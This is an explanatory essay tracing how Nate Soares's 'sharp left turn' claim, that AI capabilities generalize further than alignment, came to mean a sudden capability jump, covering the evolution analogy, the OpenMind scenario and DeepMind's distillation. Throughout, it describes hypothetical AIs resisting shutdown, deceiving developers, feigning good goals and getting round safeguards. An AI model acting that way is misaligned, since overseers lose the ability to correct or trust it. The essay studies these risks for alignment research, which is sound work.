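# How the term "sharp left turn" came to mean a sudden jump in AI capability

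## What did Nate Soares mean by the sharp left turn?

The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's forecast of how the training of advanced AI systems could fail. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that the abilities of some future AI will begin to work far outside the situations its developers trained it on, but that its good behavior will not extend to those new situations. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. Within months, other writers were using his phrase for any rapid rise in AI capability, regardless of how the AI behaved. Because the two uses overlap, people who argue about the sharp left turn can have different events in mind without noticing.

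### The vocabulary

Soares wrote for LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and assumed his readers knew its terms.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. Soares mostly used "alignment" for a more basic problem than the ethical question people often associate with the word, which is whose values the machine should have. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), he wrote that most of the difficulty lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and much less of it in deciding what to point it at. He also set a low bar for success, since a footnote to his 2022 post counts an AI as "safe" if it has less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

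Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behavior by hand. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, run it on examples or tasks, score the results, and change the numbers slightly to improve the score, usually by gradient descent. After many repetitions, the network does well in the kinds of situations it was trained on, which are called its training distribution.

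A system generalizes when it keeps working in situations unlike those it was trained on. A network that learned to recognize dogs from daylight photographs and still recognizes them at night has generalized a little. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives the much broader example of human brains, which can do astrophysics and category theory although evolution never selected for either. People usually mean abilities of that breadth when they speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

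Soares worried that an AI system's skills might carry over to unfamiliar situations while its good behavior did not. The system would then be competent at something its developers never wanted, whereas a system whose skills failed in those situations would merely be useless there.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one years or decades. Soares did not use the word in his post, but his readers had been arguing about takeoff for a long time, and many of them had that argument in mind when they read his forecast.

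### The June 2022 post

LessWrong's topic page, *Sharp Left Turn*, dates the post to June 15, 2022. Soares had cut the text from a longer piece. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, helped write it, rearranged parts of it, added some passages to smooth the transitions, and put it online while Soares was traveling. At the start of the post, Soares told readers that he was "not terribly happy with it" and was publishing it on the theory that it was better than nothing. Because two people worked on the wording and Soares did not consider it a finished statement, there is reason not to read too much into any single adjective.

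Soares wanted to explain why he was pessimistic. Almost nobody seemed to be working on the parts of the alignment problem he considered central, and the sharp left turn was his attempt to describe one of them. He did not think the problem was extraordinarily hard, which was the reason most people gave for pessimism. He compared it to mastering a scientific field, as humanity has done many times, except that people would probably need to master this one before they had spent much time working with real AGIs, since an accident with one could kill everybody within a few years.

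Soares predicted that a team would at some point build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He thought it probably would not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as nobody had to breed generations of humans for rocket engineering before the Moon landing. He also predicted that the alignment its developers had observed in familiar situations would turn out to be shallow and would not hold in new ones.

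Soares's original claim was that once an AI's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training distribution, they will generalize further than its alignment.

Soares summed up his position at the end of the post in nearly those words. He added a separate prediction, that capabilities will start to generalize in this way, and a qualification, that alignment fails "by default", meaning unless somebody finds a technical solution first. He also made some remarks about speed, and said in a footnote that he was not talking about an AI that improves itself. In the middle of the post he admitted that he was summarizing his view instead of arguing for it. The post describes why alignment should fail as capabilities generalize, and offers one historical analogy and one invented story, but no experiments or mathematics.

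### Why the two should come apart

The claim seems odd at first, because the same training process instills both the skills and the good behavior. Why would the skills generalize to new situations if the good behavior doesn't?

Soares proposed that useful reasoning is an "attractor well". In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl rolls to the bottom. Very different training tasks, he argued, reward the same general lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. Those lessons also share a simple logical structure, which he compared to the way a few laws of arithmetic underlie countless separate facts about pooling and dividing apples. So if developers push a system hard enough, from almost any direction, it tends to develop such reasoning. Natural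 selection produced it without foresight. Even a little progress toward it can have dramatic results, since humans are still fairly unprincipled thinkers in his view and can already do far more than chimpanzees.

The well has a free parameter, however, which in mathematics is a quantity the equations leave open. Here it is the goal, because the well determines only how to think. Careful planning helps both a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to rob a bank, and getting better at planning doesn't change what either of them wants. If developers want a system to have a particular goal, something has to instill that goal and maintain it, and Soares saw no second well that would do this.

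Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had made the same argument shortly before in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He ends item 21 by stating that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far. This is Soares's claim almost word for word, without the metaphor of the turn. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, describes Soares's post as an elaboration of that point.

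Yudkowsky explained the asymmetry by comparing false beliefs with wrong goals. If a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, its score drops, and gradient descent corrects the belief. As he put it, reality "hits back" at bad beliefs. If the system's goal matches the developers' goal in every situation they test but differs elsewhere, the difference causes no failed predictions and doesn't lower the score, so gradient descent doesn't correct it.

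The argument so far shows only that alignment might be left behind. Soares also held that the slide into the well would damage whatever alignment was already there, because a wide range of goals share the same useful intermediate steps. For example, an AI with almost any goal will do better at it if it stays switched on. Writers on AI risk call such steps convergent instrumental goals. Developers want the AI to be corrigible, which means that it lets them correct it or shut it down, and they can train it to behave that way. But the more capably the system reasons about how to reach its goal, the more clearly that reasoning counts against letting anyone shut it down.

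Yudkowsky illustrated the conflict with arithmetic. Suppose a system has seen so many sums that it has learned the common core of arithmetic, and you train it to hold, as a single exception, that 222 plus 222 equals 555. It may give the answer you want on problems like those in training, but on problems far from the training set, the machinery that gets everything else right will very likely override the exception. Soares used the same comparison. On this view, a trained willingness to be shut down is an exception to good planning, and planning that generalizes will override it.

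Holden Karnofsky's later *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) explains the mechanism in more detail. It summarizes a long conversation between the two, and Soares reviewed the text and broadly endorsed its account of his view. They discussed whether developers could safely train an AI to do important alignment research, a narrower question than the turn itself. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, chose a training method that he thought was well on the safe side. Developers take a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, train it to predict text, and then use about ten rounds of reinforcement to make it act exactly like a particular researcher, called Alice. Alice is a decent person, so a faithful copy of her ought to be safe.

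Soares expected trouble anyway. At the edge of human knowledge, the model cannot predict Alice's next step by matching it to steps it has seen before. It has to learn her general habits, such as asking what she is really trying to achieve, clearing obstacles, and keeping her options open. Human text is full of those habits, but her decency is much harder to learn from it because nearly everything she does fits other explanations. Even if Alice secretly wanted to conquer the world and turn it into paperclips, she would not murder strangers for their money, since that is a poor way to conquer the world. The model can therefore predict her very well without learning what actually restrains her.

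Soares argued that an AI system will probably learn both habits of pursuing goals and habits of avoiding harm imperfectly. Outside training, if a habit of pursuing goals fails, the system can notice that it isn't making progress and adjust. It gets no such signal when a habit of avoiding harm fails, so that error remains. Soares was about 85 percent confident in his side of the argument. Karnofsky thought the danger was possible but much less likely than that, at least with some training methods.

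### Apes, genes and condoms

Soares's central analogy was human evolution, the only known case of a blind optimizing process producing general intelligence. Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring or those of its relatives. While our ancestors were apes, their behavior served this end well enough, even though they could not reason about genes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and doing so helped pass on their genes.

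People today can understand inclusive genetic fitness and plan their lives around it, but hardly anyone lives that way. People invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who told them to give up good food and eat by a calculation of reproductive advantage. The drives that natural selection gave humans were good proxies for fitness in the old environment. When human abilities began to reach far beyond that environment, people kept following those drives even when doing so no longer promoted fitness.

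In the analogy, selection stands for the training process, fitness for what the developers want, and the drives for the alignment they observe in the lab. We know that selection favored fitness, but knowing this doesn't motivate us to pursue it. Soares added that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire themselves to enjoy meals only as a means to reproduction. Similarly, an AI might understand its developers' wishes perfectly and have no inclination to adopt them.

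Yudkowsky drew two further lessons from the same history. First, natural selection relentlessly applied a simple and exact criterion, fitness, yet it did not produce creatures who pursue fitness. He concluded that even very hard training on a precisely defined score does not make that score the AI's goal. Second, the failure can appear late. By his rough dating, farming came some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and people who took it up still served their genes, so an observer at that point would have found nothing wrong. Many of the old links between behavior and fitness broke at about the same time much later, when contraception arrived amid a burst of other technology.

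People disagree about how much AI developers should infer from one species, humans. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the human sharp left turn had causes specific to evolution.

### OpenMind

Soares invented a company called OpenMind to show what the failure would look like from inside a laboratory. Its staff train various AI systems in video games and other simulated environments. They describe an objective in English, and simple training is enough to make the systems pursue it. To get the systems to accept being switched off, the staff train them to let characters marked as operators remove them from a game. They also train them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they learn to avoid large side effects. When given moral dilemmas, the systems learn the right answers as readily as they learn anything else. The staff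 conclude that alignment was easy and that they must have been lucky.

In Soares's scenario, one of the systems then takes the turn. The staff had trained it out of a reasoning error in which it convinced itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that correction generalizes fine. They had also trained it to let operators shut it down, but that training fails to generalize, and the AI begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff where deception helps. Test results from before the turn would not have shown this difference. Wishful thinking is a handicap whatever the goal, so everything that makes the system more capable also favors the correction, while a capable system has reasons to discard its training to accept shutdown.

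Yudkowsky and Soares would say that OpenMind cannot simply train the system in dangerous situations as well, for a reason Yudkowsky gives in his list. To correct dangerous behavior by training, developers have to let it happen and then score it, and with a sufficiently powerful AI they would not survive to score it. They must therefore train under safe conditions and rely on the result to carry over to unsafe ones, which it will not do if the original claim is right.

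In a footnote, Soares predicted that people would be reassured when AI systems handled moral dilemmas well. He pointed out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. But it does not follow that chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be more likely than enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger drives after reading about genetic fitness. He expected AI systems to do better and better on various measures of alignment in the years before the sharp left turn, and he expected these results to make people complacent.

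OpenMind also shows why he placed this problem upstream of two others that MIRI had worked on for longer: directing an AI toward a chosen objective and keeping it corrigible. In an old test of Yudkowsky's that combines the two, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying cells takes great capability. Making strawberries rather than something else shows that the developers can direct the system, and its stopping afterward shows that it is corrigible, or else very well attuned to what people mean by doing nothing. The staff of OpenMind had good evidence of both direction and corrigibility, but they had gathered all of it before the turn.

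### The July sequel

MIRI's index of its write-ups from that year, *2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion*, lists the three texts in a row: Yudkowsky's list, the June post, and a sequel, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which appeared on July 12. In the sequel, Soares asked whether each research proposal he knew of would still work if the AI took a sharp left turn. Most of the piece is dialogues with imaginary versions of real researchers, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the researchers.

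Soares criticized a proposal he associated with Owen Cotton-Barratt, which was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replied that truthfulness would be a lovely property, but asked how to instill it and how to preserve it after the turn. He thought nobody knew how to build an AGI that would reliably keep making as much diamond as possible once its capabilities had generalized, and truth is far harder to specify than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a lattice. Cotton-Barratt himself answered in the comments that his truthfulness project had never been meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He thought it could help in other ways, and he did not accept that he had missed the point.

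In another exchange, Soares explained a part of the argument that the June post had barely touched. Vivek Hebbar, in Soares's paraphrase, asked why an AI's goals should lag behind its capability if developers could score outcomes correctly, since every step of training would then teach the AI a little about both how to pursue things and what to pursue. Soares answered that this assumes all of the capability comes from training. He expected much of it to come from elsewhere, just as much of what modern humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. When an AI gains ability through its own thinking and learning, training no longer corrects its goals with each gain.

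Soares made the same reply to Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a plan to train a second system that reports what the first one knows. He also worried that the first system's thoughts might become harder to read. For example, scientists who scanned the brains of mammals throughout evolution might become rather good at decoding the visual cortex, but their tools would be of little help once one lineage developed language and abstract thought and began reasoning about topology.

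Soares was more favorable toward John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that humans might be able to understand even an alien mind's concepts. Soares doubted the hypothesis but still considered the work a genuine attempt at the problem, because if it succeeded, people might be able to find a chosen concept inside an AI that had already taken the turn and aim the AI at it.

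In a footnote, Soares counted about three lines of research with MIRI's support that addressed some part of the problem. One other, or two if he included very ambitious work on understanding the insides of neural networks, might help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations. Two more might provide small gains in safety. Nine or more either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. He wrote that he was slightly and pleasantly surprised that the count was not worse, but that most of the field's working hours were going into the last group.

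## Does the original claim require a sudden jump in capability?

Soares's closing summary, that capabilities generalize further than alignment, doesn't mention speed, but he uses several words about speed elsewhere in the post. People later used "sharp left turn" for any rapid or discontinuous rise in AI capability, whatever happened to alignment. If Soares meant speed to be part of his claim, this later "jump" meaning is closer to his than it first appears. Whether it distorted the term depends partly on how much suddenness the original claim included.

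### The wording that suggests suddenness

The word "sharp" is little help in working out whether Soares meant a sudden jump. It can suggest speed, and a reader commenting on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* pictured "something getting out of control overnight", although Byrnes himself does not think the turn has to happen that fast. Strictly, though, the sharpness of a turn is how much the direction changes over a given distance, and a driver can take a sharp bend slowly. Soares never explained the metaphor. He introduced it in quotation marks, as "some sort of" sharp left turn, and further down he called the same event a "hard" left turn.

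His other wording is harder to reconcile with a gradual change. He wrote that the AI's capabilities "leap forward" and that its alignment turns out to be shallow "in the same stroke". In the OpenMind story, capabilities "quickly improve" outside the training distribution while the alignment fails. He gave no timescale in either place, so "quickly" could mean hours or years, but "leap" implies that the increase isn't slow.

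The best evidence that the original claim requires a sudden jump comes from an argument Soares says he often has. People tell him that before a small team could build an AGI good enough at biotechnology and engineering to kill everyone, some larger body, such as a government, would surely have a slightly worse one, and that this would keep any single AI from taking control of the future. They assume that capability rises gradually, so the second-best AI is never far behind. Soares replies that natural selection worked continuously and still produced a species that "sharply kinked" the capability curves. Using machines, humans fly much faster and higher than other animals and carry much more cargo.

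His opponents reply that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, that humans were not so far above the evolutionary trend, or that their advantage was simply the invention of culture, which AI cannot use to overtake a civilization that already has it. Soares doesn't respond to these arguments, and instead remarks that failing to believe the hard problem exists is one sure way to avoid tackling it.

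These opponents have only doubted that one AI will pull far ahead of the rest. They have said nothing about whether alignment generalizes, yet Soares treats them as doubting the hard problem itself. His remark therefore gave readers some reason to think that a sudden jump was part of the problem.

### The wording that points to breadth

When Soares introduces the phrase, however, he describes the turn by the breadth of a system's abilities. He says systems begin to work very well in domains far beyond their training, and that these domains let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He then predicts that alignment will fail once capabilities generalize "in this particular way". That wording refers to breadth, so the prediction doesn't depend on whether the change is sudden or takes ten years.

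A month later, Soares restated the idea in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* without saying how fast the change would happen. But he used "sharp left turn" to name only the change in capability, and treated what happens to alignment as a further fact about that change. The phrase was therefore less precise than the claim from the start.

The June footnotes help somewhat. In one of them, an imaginary questioner asks whether Soares means recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each generation is better at making the next, and notes that he has said elsewhere that this might not play a central role before humanity dies out. Soares replies that he doesn't mean that. He says an AI could take a sharp left turn that way, but humans have left the other animals far behind without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to do it. He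 means "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous".

In this footnote, Soares denies that AI has to drive the rise, but he doesn't say how fast the rise is. A laboratory staffed entirely by humans could stumble on a better training method and get a huge improvement in a week. The footnote counts against suddenness only indirectly, because when someone asks Soares what the turn is, he describes a kind of intelligence, which can arrive at any speed.

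In another footnote, asked whether any evidence could persuade him that alignment is easy, Soares says that "full superintelligence without a sharp left turn" obviously would, though too late to be of use. If the turn were just the arrival of very general capability, superintelligence without one would be impossible, so the phrase must include something more here, which could be suddenness or the failure of alignment. The failure of alignment fits better because the question was about alignment, but the wording allows both.

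Yudkowsky's list is clearer, because he numbered his points. In item 15 of the text on MIRI's site, he writes that fast capability gains "seem likely" and may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. In item 21, under a different heading, he concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and he calls this "the central result". He doesn't mention speed there or in item 22, where he repeats the point. He believed both claims, but he hedged the one about speed and stated the other flatly. Bensinger, who helped Soares with the June post, also kept speed separate the following year. In the first of ten numbered points in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he predicts that AGI able to do science and engineering will vastly outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)".

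Soares made a similar distinction, though it is easier to miss. He calls the scenario in which a single AI comes to threaten the whole world "my guess for how AI progress goes", and he calls his closing summary, about capabilities and alignment, "my position".

### Four things the phrase can mean

Someone who predicts a sharp left turn might be predicting that an AI's capabilities will extend to more situations than its alignment does. The gap is the number of situations that the system handles competently but not as its developers intend. If a system is competent in 60 kinds of situation and does what its developers want in 50 of them, the gap is 10. A situation in which the system fails harmlessly doesn't add to the gap, because the system isn't competent there.

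The person might instead be predicting a fast rise, meaning a large gain in capability per month or year. You could measure this without knowing anything about the system's goals.

A third possibility is a discontinuity, a rise much larger than the earlier trend predicts for that period. People often confuse this with speed, but a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years while staying on its trend. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point with the history of British economic output. The Industrial Revolution was an enormous change, but on a long chart it is part of a smooth exponential curve. A discontinuity can also be slow, as when a skill that has improved by one percent a year starts improving by three.

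*Continuity assumptions* distinguishes "steep bits" from "true discontinuities", and applies the distinction to generality as well as speed. An AI's reasoning might become general all at once or by degrees. People who expect a sudden change tend to sort systems into non-general ones before it and general ones after it, as Soares does when he writes of "pre-left-turn AIs". If his claim contains a discontinuity, it most likely falls between systems whose abilities stay close to their training and systems whose abilities don't. But a developer could take years to turn the first kind of system into the second, and there may be no single day on which the change happens.

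Finally, the person might be predicting that AI will drive the rise through recursive self-improvement. MIRI had discussed this possibility for many years, and some readers read it into the June post despite the footnote. Three years later, Clara Collier made a version of the same assumption when she reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the magazine Asterisk, calling an intelligence explosion a key plank of their story. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written the book's scenario around AIs that can't improve themselves much, to show that their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The book came much later than the post and makes a broader case, so it can't prove what Soares meant in 2022, but it is consistent with his footnote.

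### A jump without a gap, and a gap without a jump

Suppose there are 100 task domains, such as writing software, designing proteins and negotiating contracts. An AI is competent in 40 of them and acts as its developers intend in all 40. It has been gaining competence in 10 more domains each year.

In case A, a new training method raises the AI system's competence from 40 domains to 90 in one month. At the old rate it would have gained less than one domain in that time, so this is a discontinuity. The system still acts as intended in all 90 domains, so there is no gap between its capability and its alignment.

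In case B, competence keeps rising in a straight line, without a sudden jump, by 10 domains a year, and reaches 90 after five years. Alignment follows it up to 45 and then stalls. The gap between them is 15 domains after two years, 35 after four and 45 after five.

| | Competent at the end | Acts as intended | Time taken | Jump? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 90 domains | 90 domains | 1 month | yes | 0 |
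| Case B | 90 domains | 45 domains | 5 years | no | 45 |

Under the jump meaning, only case A is a sharp left turn. Under the original claim, only case B is, because in case A alignment generalized as far as capabilities did. Soares would welcome case A because it would show that some training method can make good behavior generalize to 50 new domains at once, which he thought nobody knew how to do.

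In both cases, the gap widens when competence grows faster than alignment. The original claim requires this to continue for long enough to matter. A jump is very fast growth in competence, whatever happens to alignment. In case B, competence grows slowly, but the gap still widens because alignment stops improving after the first six months.

The example is milder than what Soares predicted, because the system doesn't lose any alignment it already had. If alignment in case B fell back from 45 domains to 20, the gap would be 70. Counting domains also treats them all as equal, while Soares was worried about the ones that let a system reshape the world. A gap in virus design alone could be fatal, which makes it far worse than a gap in 45 word games.

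### What speed adds

In case C, competence jumps from 40 to 90 in a month, as in case A, and alignment stalls at 45, as in case B. The final gap between competence and alignment is the same as in case B, but almost anyone would prefer case B.

Developers have more time to respond in case B than in case C. If they test their system every three months, in case B they get 18 rounds of tests between the gap opening and its reaching 45. In case C the gap opens on about the third day and reaches its full size before the first test. If they can repair alignment at a rate of 10 domains a year, that is just enough to keep the gap from opening at all in case B. In case C they would need about four and a half years to catch up, with a system that is already competent in 90 domains. The Astral Codex Ten essay also argues that takeoff speed matters because a gradual rise makes the danger obvious while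 there is still time to prepare.

Whether a change counts as fast therefore depends on how long repairs take. Yudkowsky calls the rise of modern humans quick, even though it took 50,000 years, because natural selection had only about 2,000 human generations to respond. An AI that improved steadily over five years could likewise change too fast for its developers to correct if their repairs took ten.

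Yudkowsky also expects a sharp gain in capability to expose many failures at about the same time, unless the operators have foreseen them. A team that could fix any one of these failures in a month might not be able to handle twenty that appear in the same week.

This suggests an argument that the original claim does require a jump. If capability rises in small steps, developers can check the system after each one and train away any problems, so alignment never falls far behind. On this view, case B describes a careless laboratory. With competent developers, only a jump could leave alignment far behind capability, so the forecast would rest on an unstated assumption of suddenness. Collier makes a version of this argument in her review, writing that humanity gets more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

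Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that small steps help less than they seem to. Yudkowsky expects some problems not to appear while a system is still weak enough to be safe. His example is an AI that deliberately behaves better than it is to deceive its programmers. He reasons that if this problem appears at a typical point, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, when the system may already be hiding things. He adds that an AI can't seriously consider overpowering its creators until it expects to succeed. So the developers in case B might run all 18 rounds of tests and see nothing wrong. Soares also told Hebbar that a system that gains ability through its own thinking and learning can become much more capable between one round of training and the next.

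Harms accepts that going slowly is broadly helpful and supports policies that would slow AI down. But he doubts that slowness is enough, because the work that aligns an AI on Monday also has to be relevant on Tuesday. He also thinks the word "continuous" misleads people into expecting "slow". The scenario AI 2027 extrapolated what its forecasters considered a predictable trend and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

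In these answers, Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing about systems that nobody had built yet. Someone who rejects their arguments, and thinks that problems will mostly show up early and that fixes will mostly last, can reasonably conclude that alignment will fall badly behind only if capability jumps. But that person disagrees with Soares about what would make his claim come true, and the claim itself is still about the gap between capability and alignment.

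### What the claim needs

The original claim requires an AI's abilities to generalize far beyond its training, and its alignment to generalize less far. This leads to disaster only if the developers also fail to close the gap in time. A rapid rise in ability makes that failure more likely, but so does deception, or a fix that stops working at the next level of ability. DeepMind researchers who restated the claim later that summer marked suddenness as optional, which fits the June text well.

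Soares's larger scenario requires more than the original claim does. For one AI to threaten the entire world more or less single-handedly, it has to get far ahead of its rivals, and it is hard to see how it could do that if every laboratory were making the same gradual progress. That is why he brought up the "sharply kinked" curves in reply to people who expected a rival AI to keep the leader in check. A world with many roughly equal AIs, all competent and none aligned, would contradict that scenario but confirm the original claim.

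People who took "sharp left turn" to imply suddenness were therefore right that Soares meant to imply it, and he probably believed it. They had much less reason to leave out alignment, because both times he describes an AI's capabilities as leaping or quickly improving, he says in the same sentence that its alignment fails. They also had little reason to leave out breadth. Even where he uses the phrase for the capability change alone, he means abilities that extend across many domains far from training. An AI that went overnight from failing at three-digit addition to getting every sum right would have made a sudden jump, but it would not have become general enough to be dangerous.

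## How did rapid increase become part of the definition?

In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, safety researchers at the AI lab DeepMind, published a distillation of the June post, meant to be clearer than the original. They listed a sudden rise in capability as an optional part of the idea. In November, the second part of the distillation opened with a sentence that defined a sharp left turn as a "possible rapid increase in AI system capabilities" and didn't mention alignment.

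Krakovna explained why the team took this on in *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, an interview Michaël Trazzi published in January 2023. She had found the original "a bit vague", and her discussions with colleagues showed that they interpreted it differently. They needed to agree on an interpretation because they would want to redirect their research toward a sharp left turn if they thought one was likely enough. She also felt that the original lacked a mechanism, since Soares had pointed to human evolution without explaining what would have to happen inside a machine-learning system.

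### Three claims and two options

The team began with the claim that capabilities will generalize far, meaning that some AI system will perform impressively and also do well in new domains that nobody optimized it for. They considered this essential because nobody is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity, so it would have to do that with skills it learned for other purposes. In the interview, Krakovna doubted that the internet contains many workable plans for taking over the world. An AI would have to come up with something new, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did in a famous game when its 37th move was one no human had thought of.

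The second claim was that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition, because the new system gets its abilities from something new or reaches a qualitatively higher level. The third was that humans won't be able to intervene. They might not notice in time, because the change is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or they might notice but not make enough progress on alignment.

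Under the claim about capabilities, the team added two sub-claims that would make the threat worse. Capabilities in different domains might all generalize at the same time, and they might do so in a "discrete phase transition" instead of continuously. In physics, a phase transition is a change such as water freezing, which happens at a particular temperature even when the water cools steadily. The team marked both sub-claims "optional", so someone could reject them and still accept the rest.

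The team made one subtle change. Soares had predicted that a system's alignment would fail to generalize, whereas they predicted that alignment techniques would fail. A technique can stop working on a system that stays aligned, and the second part of the distillation relies on this difference.

The wording also made the phase transition look less optional than its label suggested. The claims about alignment and human intervention both refer to "this transition", but the only transition the team had described by then was the optional one. Someone skimming the headings would probably conclude that there had to be a sudden change, although the claims still make sense if "this transition" means any passage from narrow to general ability, however long it takes.

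For most of the claims, the team cited numbered items in Yudkowsky's list, including his version of the attractor-well argument. They cited item 15, on fast capability gains, for the claim that gains in different domains happen together, but cited nothing for the phase transition.

### Far generalization

In all of the team's mechanisms for far generalization, an AI does some of its learning or reasoning outside the process that trains it. Soares had raised this possibility in his reply to Hebbar. Like him, the team took human culture as the model, and they added that culture changes faster than genetic evolution.

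An AI could do something similar by writing documents to itself. For example, it could record which approaches worked on a task and read the record before the next one. It would get better with each task without anyone adjusting the numbers in its network. It might also search for better prompts to give itself.

Training might also happen to produce a general learning procedure, which would replace a collection of tricks that each work in one domain. A system with this procedure could learn new fields quickly, including ones its developers never thought of. The team added some suggestions from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A model might run a search or a kind of natural selection internally, reason about how to think better, or set other agents to work.

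The remaining mechanisms give the system more memory or more time to think. Developers might let it keep a memory that grows until it reaches a critical point, and alignment methods might appear to work until then. They might try to limit its memory and fail, because its outputs affect the world and its later inputs contain information about those outputs. Or the system might read an explanation of step-by-step reasoning and start to think more efficiently, so that the same computing power gives it a subjective week of thought instead of a day. If its developers had designed their safeguards for a system with a day to look for a way around them, it would now have a week.

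These explanations are supposed to cover how far capabilities generalize, with speed left for later, but the team separated "far" from "fast" more cleanly in their headings than in their examples. In the examples, culture is faster than genes, a general learning procedure "greatly increases the rate of learning", and the extra thinking time comes from a "sharp increase". This doesn't show how long the whole change takes, since an AI could spend ten years accumulating notes before they made it dangerous.

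### A rapid transition

The team used the idea of a capability overhang to explain how the change could be sudden. In this scenario, an AI gets steadily better at many skills but can't use them well because it lacks a single other skill. Then it receives some input that makes its existing abilities much more effective.

Suppose an AI's results in any field are only as good as the weaker of two abilities, its knowledge of the field and its skill at planning long projects. On a scale of 100, it scores 60 for knowledge of chemistry, 70 for law and 80 for programming, but only 10 for planning, so its results are 10 in all three fields. Gaining more knowledge wouldn't improve them. If its planning then goes from 10 to 90 in a week, its results rise to 60, 70 and 80, even though its knowledge of the three fields hasn't changed.

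The shared bottleneck explains why the results improve together, but they improve suddenly only if the missing ability arrives suddenly. If planning rose by 10 points a year, the results in all three fields would rise at the same rate, and chemistry would take five years to reach 60.

The team's examples are therefore mostly things that could happen in a short time. A system might acquire situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and how its training and deployment work, and can use this knowledge in its plans. It might discover how to get much more out of low-quality data. The team also drew an analogy with few-shot prompting, in which a user puts a few worked examples into a language model's input. The examples bring out an ability the model already had, and it then does a task it had seemed unable to do.

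The team connected the overhang to alignment only in this analogy. They reasoned that if the right input can release an ability after training, any alignment technique that adjusts the network during training becomes irrelevant. The rest of the overhang argument would apply equally to an AI that remained well behaved.

One objection is that AI companies work hard on every skill that is worth money, so they would find an obvious bottleneck and remove it gradually. Progress in economically important fields would then look smooth, and developers could test their alignment methods on slightly weaker systems first. This objection seems convincing for skills that companies measure and sell, such as programming, but less so for situational awareness, which might improve a lot before anyone thought to measure it.

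The August text ended there, with a promise to discuss in a later post how alignment techniques would fail. For three months, readers of the distillation had two sets of mechanisms for the rise in capability but none for the failure of alignment, the part that had worried Soares.

### The new opening sentence

On November 1, researchers at DeepMind published *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments about how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. It accurately summarizes Soares's original claim and his reasons for it, and doesn't say that capabilities must rise quickly.

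But a few lines later, the reviewers list as a weakness that there is little evidence of sharp left turns in machine learning, where training brings out capabilities gradually and "without discontinuity". Even in grokking, where a network that has long since memorized its training examples abruptly starts to do well on new ones, they say the underlying circuits arguably develop gradually. Smooth progress is evidence against a jump, but it can't show whether alignment keeps up with capability. The reviewers had summarized the original claim and then looked for evidence of a sudden jump. They did add that the lack of evidence was "not unexpected" under Soares's model.

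The second part of the distillation, published on November 25, opens by defining the sharp left turn as a possible rapid increase in capabilities "such as planning and world modeling". A few lines later, it lists the three claims but omits the two optional ones. A reader therefore sees "rapid" in the definition but isn't told that the same team had called a sudden transition optional.

The team was describing a plan for getting through a sharp left turn safely, so they needed the term to mean a rise in capability, whether or not alignment failed. If failure were part of the definition, no system could stay aligned through a sharp left turn. Soares had also used the phrase this way when he wrote of keeping a system aligned "through that sharp left turn". But he meant a rise in breadth, which the new definition suggests only through its two examples, both very general skills.

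In the plan, developers look for a model with good goals before the turn and rely on it to protect those goals during the turn. The order in which the model learns things matters, because a model that comes to understand its training while it still has bad goals may pretend to have good ones. The developers therefore keep testing the model, and they start the search again if they find bad goals or early signs of deception, if the model becomes aware of its situation before it has goals, or if they expect a phase transition and the model isn't aligned yet. If they find that the model has good goals but isn't aware of its situation, they train it to be aware.

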